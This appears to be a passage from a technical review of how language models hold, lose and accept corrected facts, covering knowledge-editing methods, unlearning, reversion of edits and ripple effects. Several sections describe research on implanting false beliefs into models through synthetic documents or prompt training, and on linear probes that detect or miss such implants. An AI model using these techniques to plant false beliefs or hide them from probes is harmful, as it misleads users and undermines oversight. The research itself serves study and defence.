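The paper's clearer result is that gradient ascent removed the ordinary sentence pairs quickly but badly damaged translation, while removing the random strings took longer and did little damage, even when both had appeared equally often. Baluta and colleagues found that removing the sentence pairs also removed similar training examples. An isolated item can therefore be slow but safe to remove, so researchers need to specify whether "harder" refers to the number of steps or the side effects.

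Image classifiers provide a case where the method reverses the trend. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, scored how far a classifier had memorised each image:

memorisation = P(correct label | image in training) − P(correct label | image left out).

Researchers unlearned groups of 3,000 images with low, medium or high memorisation scores and compared each result with a classifier trained from scratch without those images. Most methods did worse on the highly memorised images. Two methods that retrain the classifier on new labels did better on them, and relabelling is more like correction than other forms of unlearning are.

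But the reversal can be explained by how Zhao and colleagues scored the methods. A method scored well if it matched a classifier trained from scratch without the images in question. That classifier usually gets highly memorised images wrong and easily learned images right. Relabelling lowers accuracy on both kinds, so it matches the classifier only on the memorised images. The result therefore doesn't show that strongly held labels are easier to replace.

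Memorisation in this sense is also almost the opposite of frequency. If thousands of documents state that Paris is the capital of France, leaving out one of them changes almost nothing, so that document's score is close to zero. A high score indicates an unusual example that the model could have learned only by seeing it. A widely repeated error might therefore count as strong when measured by frequency, and a one-off error when measured by memorisation.

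### Accepting a correction in the prompt

*LMEnt* tested corrections in the prompt by giving the model a statement such as "The capital of France is Rome", followed by the opening of the same sentence, and counting how often the model continued with Rome. The false answers were of the right type and had appeared with the subject during training. The researchers then separated rare pairs, which occurred together in 1 to 10 training steps, from common pairs, which occurred together in more than 100.

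Old answers that were common in training were harder to displace, and this made the most difference. How often the new answer had appeared with the subject had a smaller effect. The model accepted new answers more often when they had rarely appeared with the subject, which is surprising given the finding that improbable answers are harder to install.

However, a name can appear often with a subject without being a probable answer to the question. A model may have been trained on thousands of passages that mention Lyon and France, and have learned from them that Lyon is a French city but not the capital. That could make "The capital of France is Lyon" harder for the model to accept than the same claim about a city it has learned less about. When a model makes a real error, the correct answer will often share much of its training text with the subject, as Canberra does with Australia. That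 text should mostly support the correction, so the *LMEnt* result may not apply.

The pattern also changed during training. At the first checkpoint, after 10,000 steps, the 1-billion-parameter model accepted between 58% and 78% of the new answers, depending on the group. After roughly one pass through the training text, it had become resistant to new answers about facts with strong associations. For facts with weaker associations, acceptance fell, partly recovered in the middle of training and fell again towards the end.

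Frequency didn't guarantee a stable memory. Between checkpoints, the model lost some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and gained others that had appeared fewer than ten. *LMEnt* therefore also counts how often a model's answer to a question switched between right and wrong across six checkpoints. Among questions whose answers switched at least once, the final model accepted new answers more readily for those with more switches. A fact's history during training may be a better guide to how firmly the model holds it than the number of documents that mention it, but few developers keep the checkpoints needed to trace that history.

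### Whether further training becomes harder

The late decline in acceptance resembles a loss of plasticity, a model's ability to learn new things. *LMEnt* connects it with 2025 findings by Springer and colleagues that continued training was more effective from intermediate checkpoints and that excessive pre-training could make models resist fine-tuning. The connection is an analogy, since a statement in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. A general loss of plasticity would also be a different problem from an entrenched fact, because it would make both weakly and strongly held facts harder to change. A developer might then do better to start from an earlier version of the model.

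The most direct fine-tuning evidence on individual facts comes from a second dataset in Ge and colleagues' study. It contains 99 chains such as British Shorthair, cat, animal. The researchers changed either the specific link, making a British Shorthair a kind of dog, or the abstract one, making a cat a kind of plant. Before editing, the models assigned lower probability to the abstract replacements. Across the three models, the correlation between perplexingness and ineffectiveness was 0.45 to 0.89 for fine-tuning and 0.76 to 0.89 for LoRA, but at most 0.17 for ROME.

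So an unlikely new answer seems to hinder fine-tuning more than it hinders a method that calculates the change it needs. Part of this difference could again come from training that stopped too soon and left each answer's probability close to where it started. More training might remove much of the difference, but it could also damage other facts in the model.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, also arranged facts in a hierarchy, but used many more training examples. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters, using an editing method and an unlearning method they had adapted to install new answers. Accuracy on facts about specific items, at the bottom of the hierarchy, could become near-perfect with few examples, but accuracy on facts about broad concepts, at the top, levelled off lower. Smaller models changed quickly but less stably, while larger models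 needed more data to update.

Accuracy after updates also varied by subject. Of biology, economics, history and physics, history had the lowest accuracy, which sometimes barely changed even with large amounts of training data. This is consistent with entrenchment, but Luo and colleagues didn't measure how confident the models were or how often the facts had appeared in training. History questions may have been harder, or their answers may have depended on more names and dates that the update didn't cover. The lower maximum accuracy for broad concepts is ambiguous too, because an update to a broad concept has to agree with many more specific facts.

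They also compared these methods with LoRA fine-tuning on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With ten training examples, editing scored 25% on questions about the updated facts and LoRA scored 16.7%. With 1,000 examples, LoRA sometimes scored only 12.5%. The questions had four options, so editing did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. LoRA could have scored below chance because the model still favoured the old answers, but the low scores could equally be noise from a small set of questions.

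## Whether a correction removes the old answer or only covers it

A model that has been corrected to answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital may have lost its old link between Australia and Sydney, or it may still have that link and produce a stronger signal for Canberra. In either case, it passes a test on the prompt used for the correction. If the old link remains, though, the model may answer "Sydney" again when the correction is weakened by an unfamiliar context, a user who doubts the answer or further training.

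By the earlier formula for rewordings, the new answer leads by f(L + m) − L, where L is the old answer's original lead, m is the new answer's lead on the exact prompt and f is the fraction of the edit that another context receives. The old answer therefore returns when

f < L / (L + m).

Suppose an edit puts the new answer ahead by m = 4. An old answer that had led by 2 returns only if the edit loses more than two-thirds of its effect, while one that had led by 6 returns once the edit loses more than 40%. If the correction had removed the old lead, a shift of m would be enough. With a fraction f of that shift remaining, the new answer would still lead by fm, however weak the edit became.

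If robustness gives an editor one place to rewrite, a successful rewrite should leave little of the old answer that could return. If robustness entrenches errors, old answers should return, and strongly held ones should return more often. On the third view, old answers can also survive, but whether they return depends mainly on the correction method and the test. Reversion alone is therefore evidence against the first view, but it doesn't decide between the other two. That requires comparing strongly and weakly held facts, which most studies of reversion don't do.

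### Reversion in conversation

Ma and colleagues used MEMIT to install false facts in Llama-2-7B-chat and selected 50 successful edits. GPT-4 then played a user who approached each fact through related topics without stating the new answer, and human annotators read the conversations. In 38% of the conversations, the model's replies first gave the new answer, then contradicted it and returned to the old one. In another 22%, the replies contradicted the new answer without settling on either. One edit had made Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model correctly described him as a biologist, then contradicted its earlier answer about who wrote the book.

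They also tested thousands of prompts automatically. Some placed a Wikipedia passage about the subject, with the old answer deleted, before the question. Others had the user question the model's answer. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on CounterFact. It includes IKE, a method that states the new fact in the prompt without changing the model's weights.

| Method | New answer on the direct prompt | After a related passage: new / old answer | After the user raises doubts: new / old answer |
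|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.9% | 55.7% / 26.3% | 16.9% / 40.7% |
| MEMIT | 99.9% | 81.2% / 14.5% | 24.2% / 33.9% |
| IKE | 99.7% | 93.2% / 8.2% | 1.3% / 49.3% |

The fall from 99.9% to 16.9% for ROME is large, but expressing doubt is a harsh test of any fact. One of the two doubting prompts suggested the old answer, so a model could return to it by agreeing with the user. Xu and colleagues found that models also abandon unedited knowledge under similar pressure from misleading context.

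The related passages are better evidence that the old answer survives, because the model couldn't have copied it from the prompt. But survival alone doesn't determine how often the old answer returns. IKE leaves the old fact completely intact, yet it reverted less than a third as often as ROME after a related passage.

### Superficial editing

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but the old one after certain prefixes. The prefixes they used were a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question containing the old fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" after an edit that changed the model's answer to Donald Trump.

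With the Wikipedia prefix, LLaMA-3 8B returned to the old answer in 55% of cases after editing with ROME, 53% with MEMIT and 73% with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit, a newer method related to MEMIT, confines its changes to directions that have little effect on the model's other knowledge. On the plain prompts, the model had given the new answer every time after editing with any of the three methods.

Xie and colleagues built the test from cases where at least one of three editing methods had already failed, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary edits revert. The prefixes also tend to name the old answer, so the model may have copied it from the prompt instead of recalling it.

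The same problem affects their explanation. They found attention heads in the later layers that brought the old answer to the last position, but these heads might have been reading it from the prefix. Switching them off in the ROME-edited model cut the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36%, but raised the new answer's only from 16% to 21%. A smaller experiment on unlearning is less open to the objection about the prefix, because no passage about the answer came before the question. An optimised string of text made a model answer questions that it otherwise refused after unlearning. Removing the parts of the heads' output most associated with the answer cut its probability from 54% to 29%.

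*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* gives stronger evidence that the old answer survives. It uses one learned input for all facts, so the input can't contain the individual answers, and tests it on facts that weren't used to learn it. Across three models and five editing methods, the model's top answer went back to the original in 80% of cases, compared with 49% for a version of the input made of ordinary text. Some of these cases were not true recoveries, because between 3% and 15% of the edits had failed in the first place. The technique also improved recall in unedited models, so it may strengthen weak memories in general as well as undo suppression. Under either explanation, the model must have kept the old answer, though an ordinary user would be unlikely to come across such an input by chance.

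### One mask for thousands of edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* proposes a mechanism for how the old fact survives. ROME adds a small matrix to the weights it edits, so the original weights remain as part of the sum. According to the paper, the added matrix writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, and later attention layers pass on far more of this signal than they normally would, suppressing the old fact. If an edit changes Marie Curie's discovery from radium to krypton, the model still has the information that leads to radium, but the stronger signal for krypton overrides it.

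The researchers looked for this pattern by measuring how much each attention and MLP layer raised an answer's logit. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added 4.55 to the new answer's logit, compared with the 0.13 it had added to the original answer's logit before editing, and attention contributions rose sharply soon after that layer. In a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the edited layer's contribution grew only modestly, and attention contributions rose later, in layers 19 to 21. The MLP layers after the edited one behaved much as they had before the edit.

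They then tried to undo edits with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited weight matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps the weights that meet a one and deletes those that meet a zero. The researchers trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits, each with its own edited matrix, by minimising

β × KL + max(0, share deleted − S) + max(0, ln P(new) − ln P(old) + δ).

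KL measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the unedited model's, and β sets its weight. The second term penalises deleting more than a share S of the weights. The third applies until the old answer's log-probability exceeds the new one's by δ. The MEMIT test used 1,000 simultaneous edits and masked only one of the edited layers.

If each edit worked through its own set of weights, a mask trained on some edits should fail on others. The researchers tested the mask on different edits that involved the same ten relations but almost entirely different subjects.

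| Method and model | Weights deleted from the layer | Old answer ahead again, training edits | Old answer ahead again, unseen edits | Same top answer as the unedited model, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
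| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, the old answer was ahead in at most 7% of cases. The mask was not trained on most of the test subjects, so the information about them must have come from the rest of the model. Some of the recovery could still be due to chance. If many people in the dataset speak French, for example, a mask that restores the most common answer for a relation would often be right.

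The evidence that edits need this mechanism is a little weaker. Masking brought the attention contributions back down, as the explanation predicts. When the researchers kept the mask in place while making new ROME edits, success fell from 98% to 38%. But more than a third of the edits still worked, and ROME calculates each edit for the whole matrix, so deleting entries would spoil some edits whatever those entries did. The case for amplification is also stronger in GPT-2 XL than in LLaMA, where the new answers had an average probability of only about 0.02% even after editing.

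The evidence that old answers survive a correction is stronger than the evidence for why they survive. The new answer might suppress the old one or just score higher.

### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

Developers often fine-tune a model again after correcting it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) compared edited models before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions or HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions. Neither dataset was about the edited facts. Across 254 combinations of model, method and data, fine-tuning usually made the edits less successful, though by widely varying amounts.

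In the worst of the highlighted LoRA cases, the success rate for 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 fell from 93% to 50%. GPT-J was the most stable model. After full fine-tuning, it still gave the new answer for 98.7% of 1,000 MEMIT edits, compared with 99.1% before. But when GPT-J was given 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, a quarter of the successful ones failed after LoRA training.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile for the same reason that they spare other facts. The method places edits in directions that other knowledge hardly uses, so later training on other material can change those directions without penalty. If this is right, isolating a correction protects the rest of the model but makes the correction easier for later training to undo.

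An edit also depends on layers it didn't change. For 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, success fell from about 99% to 58% when the researchers fine-tuned only the edited layers, and to 60% when they fine-tuned only the others. They report 91% success after fine-tuning all layers, but that figure is identical to one they list for GPT-2 XL, and in their main results for Llama 2, success after fine-tuning all layers is between 49% and 57%. The choice of layers may therefore matter less than the paper concludes.

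Cheng and colleagues noticed that edits that lasted often had common words as their new answers, such as "English", "Islam" and "piano", while erased edits tended to have rarer ones, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. They suggest that an edit may be more likely to survive if its new answer is common and entrenched. However, the pattern comes from hand-picked examples, and the erased edits also include common words such as "Poland" and "Philadelphia".

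When fine-tuning erased an edit, the old answer didn't always return. One edit changed a model's answer about an engraver's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London, which is still a failure for a developer who wanted the correction to last. Cheng and colleagues say models often gave a common word of the same type. This complicates the idea that an edit only covers an intact fact, although fine-tuning might have changed the answer to London even without the edit.

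The edits that survived fine-tuning had also changed the model's internal vectors more than the edits that fine-tuning erased, though the comparison used only 20 prompts of each kind. This fits the formula above, in which a larger shift can lose more of its strength before the old answer returns. But a large shift can also damage the model's other predictions. In the masking study, single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average.

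### Corrections built from many documents

The best evidence that a new answer can hold up comes from Slocum and colleagues, who trained models on the synthetic documents described earlier. A language model wrote those documents in many forms, such as news articles and textbook passages, from a detailed description of a world in which the false claim was true. They compared the results with AlphaEdit and with prompts written to be as convincing as possible.

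They define belief depth by whether a claim affects the model's answers to related questions, survives scrutiny, and looks like genuine knowledge in the model's internal vectors. One of their 24 claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether this claim affected related answers, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

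Document training did well on most of these tests. Prompting also affected related answers, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout, often installing one aspect of a claim without the rest. The document-trained models kept most of their beliefs even when the researchers told them that recent training had taught them something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They also kept their beliefs in four-turn debates against another model. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, longer reasoning made little difference, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

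The internal evidence is more mixed. The researchers trained linear probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the new claims. For most claims, the probes classified the implanted version as true and the original fact as false. The researchers also ran a stricter test, searching for any direction in the model's internal representations that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true statements implanted in the same way. This test caught most of the false claims. It missed only some of the most plausible ones, namely all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a claim doesn't show that the model disbelieved it, because a probe could pick up quirks of style in the synthetic documents.

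The brittle claims that contradicted basic science or history, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, also took more documents to instill than the others, and the models were less likely to use them in practical tasks. Labeling every document as false weakened belief in these claims but had almost no effect on belief in the more plausible ones.

Among studies of lasting corrections, the one by Slocum and colleagues comes closest to comparing strong and weak old answers. Before training, they measured how much probability the model gave the false option in multiple-choice questions that also offered the true one. That probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in later success on most tests. The more firmly the model preferred the old, true answer, the harder it was to install the false one deeply, which supports the view that robustness entrenches errors. But the least plausible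 claims also conflicted with the most other knowledge, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage in this comparison. It replaces one object with another, so the researchers had to break each description into dozens of short claims, some with awkward subjects. It would probably do better on a single fact such as a country's capital. But giving it more versions of each claim didn't help, whereas varied documents were crucial to document training. When the researchers used 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead, the model still answered direct questions well but did much worse on related tasks. Document training also costs far more than an edit. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and writing the full set cost about $80 per claim.

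Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for an alternative that doesn't require training a model for each claim. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about thousands of claims. Each document came after a marked part of the prompt that stated its claim, so that the model would learn to treat any new claim placed there as true. On simple questions, it adopted 86% of unseen claims, compared with 9% before training. But when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it abandoned the claim more often than models trained on documents about a single claim.

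They also decoded the models' middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". A model that was given a false claim in its prompt, but not trained on it, produced many of these terms. A model trained on the claim produced few, so there was no sign that it internally represented the claim as false. Training on a single claim left general test scores unchanged but made the models worse at telling real things from fictional ones.

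### Does a correction have to be robust to last?

A correction can apparently hold without removing the old answer. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, the Qwen model trained on the cake claim mentioned in its reasoning that baking at 350°F was common advice, then chose 450°F anyway. It still had access to the old answer, but the new one had enough support to determine its choice. This is a single example, but it fits the wider pattern that whether the old answer survives matters less than how well the new one holds up against it.

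If the old answer survives, the new one has to be robust, and confidence on the original prompt isn't enough. ROME raised the average probability of the new answer in GPT-2 XL to 87%, while the unedited model had given its original answers only 4.5%. Yet deleting a tenth of the edited layer's weights put the old answer ahead in most cases. The corrections that lasted best came from training on many different kinds of document, which gave the new answer support across contexts. Of the five senses of robustness, stability seems to matter more for a lasting correction than confidence does.

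A correction should need more support when the wrong answer is strongly held, because that answer could return after the edit loses only part of its effect. A modest edit might be enough for a weakly held one. The results on implausible claims suggest this pattern. But Slocum and colleagues challenged their models mainly through prompts and debates, and Cheng and colleagues showed that edits can also fail under ordinary fine-tuning, so a correction that withstands argument may still be lost in later training.

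## Whether a correction reaches related facts and spares the rest

Correcting Australia's capital from Sydney to Canberra should change a model's answers to some other questions, such as which city is the capital of the country where Uluru stands. It shouldn't change where the Opera House is or what currency Australians use. Both results depend on how the model connects its facts. If related facts share internal structure, a correction might spread through it to everything that follows from the corrected fact. That would support the view that well-organised knowledge is easier to correct, but the same structure could also spread damage to facts that should stay the same.

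### Six tests of a single edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks an edit's consequences up to two steps away. One example adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince.

| Test | Example | Result wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling | Prince |
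| Composition with the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | Carminowe's profession |
| Composition through another subject | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Carminowe |
| Subject alias | The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Another sibling of Prince | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | No change |

The researchers counted only edits that had worked on the fact itself, and only test questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy across the six tests. Edits carried over to the subject's other names with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. That is higher than the roughly 62% that Yan and colleagues found for renamed subjects, perhaps because RippleEdits counts the new answer as correct if it appears anywhere in the next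 20 tokens. Scores on the other tests were much lower. In GPT-2, ROME averaged 26.5% on logical generalisation, about 38% on each kind of composition and 37.6% on facts about the subject that should have stayed the same.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better, on average beating ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 points in LLaMA. This is probably because the model can use a fact in the prompt at any step of its reasoning, whereas an edit to one layer affects only the steps that use that layer's output. A new fact can therefore change the model's answers about related facts while the old one remains intact in the weights. However, Ma and colleagues found that models often abandon prompted facts when a user doubts them.

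Entrenched old answers explain only a minority of the failures. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failed answers for each combination of method and model. With ROME, the model gave its original answer in 20.5% to 27% of these cases. In the rest, it avoided answering or gave a wrong or unrelated answer.

Results on some tests varied with the popularity of the subject being edited. When the researchers edited GPT-J with ROME, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and only 5.5% for subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. They suggest that edits to popular subjects have more consequences to get right. The two groups may also contain different relations, so the gap is probably not due to popularity alone.

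Redundant edits can help a correction reach related facts. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, found that a ROME edit in a late layer can come too late for the second step of a two-step question. Making redundant edits instead of one raised accuracy on such questions by at least 15.5 points, from roughly 16% to 32%, but made the edits less specific and the model's language less natural.

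### Training an editor to propagate

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, trained a network to produce edits that propagate. Their starting point was MEND, an older method in which a second network, called a hypernetwork, adjusts the gradient before the model learns from it. PropMEND computes the gradient for a sentence that states the new fact, passes it through the hypernetwork and applies the result to the model. During the hypernetwork's own training, the updated model then answers questions that follow from the fact, and the hypernetwork learns to reduce

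−c × average ln P(right answer | question) + KL,

where KL measures how far the model's predictions on unrelated text have moved, and c balances the two goals. MEND uses the same kind of loss, but its questions only reword the fact.

Liu and colleagues split the RippleEdits questions by whether the answer appears in the sentence stating the new fact. It does for about 32% of the propagation questions, which a model can get right by repeating what it has just learned. The table shows their results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column covers questions about facts the edit should have left alone, and only those where the answer doesn't appear in the sentence stating the new fact.

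| Method | Answer appears in the new fact | Answer doesn't appear | Facts that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on the fact | 76.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| MEMIT (statistics from RippleEdits) | 22.5% | 12.7% | 21.4% |
| Fact stated in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model could repeat the fact but not use it. On the harder questions, PropMEND did as well as putting the fact in the prompt, and it didn't impair the model's recall of other facts. Scores were low for every method, partly because a model this small often lacked the other facts it needed. For example, a model that hasn't learned who Keir Starmer's siblings are can't name the British prime minister's siblings, even if the edit taught it that Starmer is prime minister.

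Liu and colleagues wrote stories that connect an invented person or company to well-known things. One story says that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and the test asks for the currency of the country where he was born. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, PropMEND, a hypernetwork-based editing method, scored 64.0% and prompting scored 63.1%. When neither the real-world entities nor the relations had appeared in the hypernetwork's training, PropMEND fell to 17.7%, while prompting still reached 51.9%. A much larger hypernetwork with more training data raised PropMEND's 64.0% to 98.5%, but its score on unfamiliar entities and relations was still only 17.8%. PropMEND seems to have learned how particular relations propagate, but not a general way of drawing consequences.

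These results favour the third view, that the editing method matters more than how the model stores facts. The edited model had the same background knowledge throughout, while the method of adding the new fact varied. Training a smaller version of PropMEND on rewordings of facts instead of their consequences lowered its score from 56.7% to 10.6%. But the people and companies in the second set of tests were invented, so the model had no old answers about them that could hinder the edit.

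### When organised knowledge supports new learning

Mehri and Schütze provide the best evidence that compact organisation helps new information spread. In their relabelling experiments, they train a model on sentences about an invented novel in which each place has an animal as its emblem. A model that has learned to link Paris with "crab" should also link Munich with "crab", because both cities are in Europe. The training sentences never mention continents, so the model can get Munich right only by using geographic information it had already learned.

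Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how linearly each relation was organised. They took the model's vector at the last token of each subject's name, compressed it to 16 numbers, z, and fitted a linear classifier,

answer probabilities = softmax(Az + b),

where softmax turns scores into probabilities, and A and b are a fitted matrix and offset. They tested the classifier on subjects it hadn't seen and subtracted the accuracy it would get by always guessing the most common answer. The subjects reserved for the final test played no part in this.

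During fine-tuning, each model saw every training subject 80 times, in four different wordings. All eleven models learned these subjects perfectly but differed in how well they handled the remaining ones. Linearity before training had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with generalisation, so it accounted for roughly 76% to 85% of the variation between relations. How well a model could recall a relation was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74. This fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for linearity, whereas the correlation for linearity was still 0.79 to 0.86 after controlling for recall. Mehri and Schütze therefore distinguish active facts, which support further learning, from inert ones, which the model can only repeat.

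The models' errors also followed this organisation. For example, labelling Munich "zebra", the animal assigned to Asia, fits the pattern if the linear classifier also places Munich in Asia. The classifier's top three answers included the model's wrong answer in 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. The original model's top three included it in 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. A model that organises its knowledge wrongly can therefore carry the mistake into what it learns later.

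Correcting one error is a different task because the training included at least four subjects for every answer, enough to reveal a pattern, while a correction to Australia's capital supplies only one example. The model also had no previous answers about the invented emblems to displace. If a model did generalise this readily from a single correction, the result could be harmful, since correcting one town's region might also change the model's answers for neighbouring towns.

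### How a change finds its way to other facts

A simple approximation shows why the same connection can help or harm. When fine-tuning takes one small step on statement A, the loss on statement B changes by about

−η × (gradient for A · gradient for B),

where η is the learning rate and the dot stands for the inner product, which is large when the gradients point the same way. If both gradients have length 1, their cosine similarity is 0.8 and η is 0.1, the loss on B falls by 0.08, which makes B more likely. Let A be "The capital of Australia is Canberra". If B is "The capital of the country where Uluru stands is Canberra", the model has drawn the right consequence. If B is "The largest city in Australia is Canberra", the same arithmetic has made a false statement more likely.

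*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that the cosine similarity between two facts' gradients correlated with how well an edit to one carried over to the other, with correlations of up to 0.85 across models and editing methods.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, looked instead for changes anywhere in the model's knowledge, including facts with no apparent link to the edit. An update about politics, for instance, might alter an answer about music. Their measure, CLaRE, compares the vectors for two subjects at a single middle layer before any edit. For 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models, it correlated at 0.70 to 0.92 with how much editing one fact changed the model's output for the other. The correlation for gradient similarity was only 0.31 to 0.69. These correlations might be lower for randomly chosen pairs, because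 they selected pairs that covered a wide range of effects.

The formula for ROME implies that closeness should matter, because each key receives a share of the edit that depends on how well it matches the edited key. That share does not depend on whether the other fact ought to change. Baser and colleagues likewise measured the size of the change, not whether the new output was better or worse.

### Editing a model that has learned a ring

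Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied the harm in a small model whose knowledge they had designed. They arranged 2,048 entities in a ring, then in two more rings in different random orders. Each fact states which entity lies one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise of another in a given ring. A two-layer transformer trained on these facts recalled 94% to 99% of them and correctly answered 79% to 94% of questions that combined two relations in ways it hadn't seen. When the researchers plotted the model's internal vectors in two dimensions, the entities formed a ring.

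They then used ROME to install false facts. The distance of an edit is the number of places around the ring between the old answer and the new one. To measure how much the model's internal geometry had changed, they listed the distances between all pairs of entity vectors before the edit (D₀) and after it (D₁) and computed

distortion = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖,

which is 0 if nothing has moved. The table shows the average effect on one of the rings that the edit did not concern.

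| Distance from old to new answer | Change in recall | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 points | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 points | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 points | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 points | 27.3 |

Changing an answer to its neighbour on the ring did little harm, but changing it to an entity two places away destroyed most of the model's knowledge, even of a ring with an unrelated order. Neighbouring entities have similar vectors, so a small change to the vectors is enough to turn one answer into the next. A more distant answer needs a larger change, which also affects the model's other facts because they use the same vectors. The plots show the ring breaking up, which the distortion measure alone could not establish, since it would equal 1 if every distance doubled and the ring kept its shape.

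Larger models showed a similar but weaker effect. Edits made with MEMIT changed what Llama 3 8B had learned about the months, which the model also represents as a ring. Eight months after January is September, and the edits replaced that answer with August, July or June. The further the new answer was from the right one, the more distorted the ring became and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

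Nishi and colleagues conclude that edits do harm by shattering the structure that holds related facts together. Distortion of that structure is strongly linked to lost accuracy, but they didn't compare the ring model with one that had memorised the same facts without forming a ring. Such a model might have lost just as much accuracy. The experiment therefore shows how an edit can damage organised knowledge, but it doesn't establish that such knowledge is easier to damage than memorised facts.

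Real errors may be less destructive to correct when the wrong answer is close to the right one. Sydney and Canberra are both Australian cities and probably have similar vectors, so replacing one with the other may take only a small change. A model that named Lima as Australia's capital might need a more destructive correction. This reasoning extrapolates from a ring to knowledge with a much less regular shape.

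### Well-connected subjects and popular answers

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, also used artificial facts, but connected 200 entities at random through 50 relations instead of arranging them in a regular structure. In one version the entities had similar numbers of connections, and in the other a few had very many, as famous people and places do. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models of three sizes on each version, then edited the models with ROME.

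Nearly all the damage was to other facts about the edited subject. After an edit, the models still gave the right answer for over 99% of facts that used the same relation with a different subject, but for only 17% to 57% of facts about the same subject. Editing a subject with more connections tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 in the version with a few highly connected entities but only 0.26 to 0.33 in the even version.

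Part of the stronger correlation may arise because well-connected subjects have more facts that an edit can break, even if each fact is no more fragile. If an edit breaks 60% of a subject's other facts, a subject with 50 of them loses 30, while a subject with five loses three.

Takahashi and colleagues also measured how far each edit moved the subject's vector, reasoning that a robustly embedded subject needs a larger change. Larger movements generally went with more damage, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.71 in five of the six models, but the correlation disappeared in the largest model with uneven connections. This is the closest the study comes to linking robustness with damage, but the researchers measured the size of each edit and only assumed that robustness made large edits necessary.

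After an edit to one fact about a subject, some of the subject's other facts changed too. In all six models, the relations in those facts had vectors more similar to the edited relation's than the relations in the unchanged facts did. In five of the models, the answers to the changed facts also lay in denser regions, where many other answers have similar vectors, so a small shift is more likely to end at a wrong answer. Most of these differences in density were tiny, though. In one model, the averages were 0.6236 for changed facts and 0.6220 for the others.

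Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a network of 432,562 real facts checked against Wikidata. They measured a fact's popularity by how many facts in the network have the same answer. "Kiruna is in Sweden" is therefore popular if many other facts also have Sweden as their answer, even if few people have heard of Kiruna. This measure correlates only modestly with how often the answer entity appears in Wikipedia (0.41) and with its page views (0.26).

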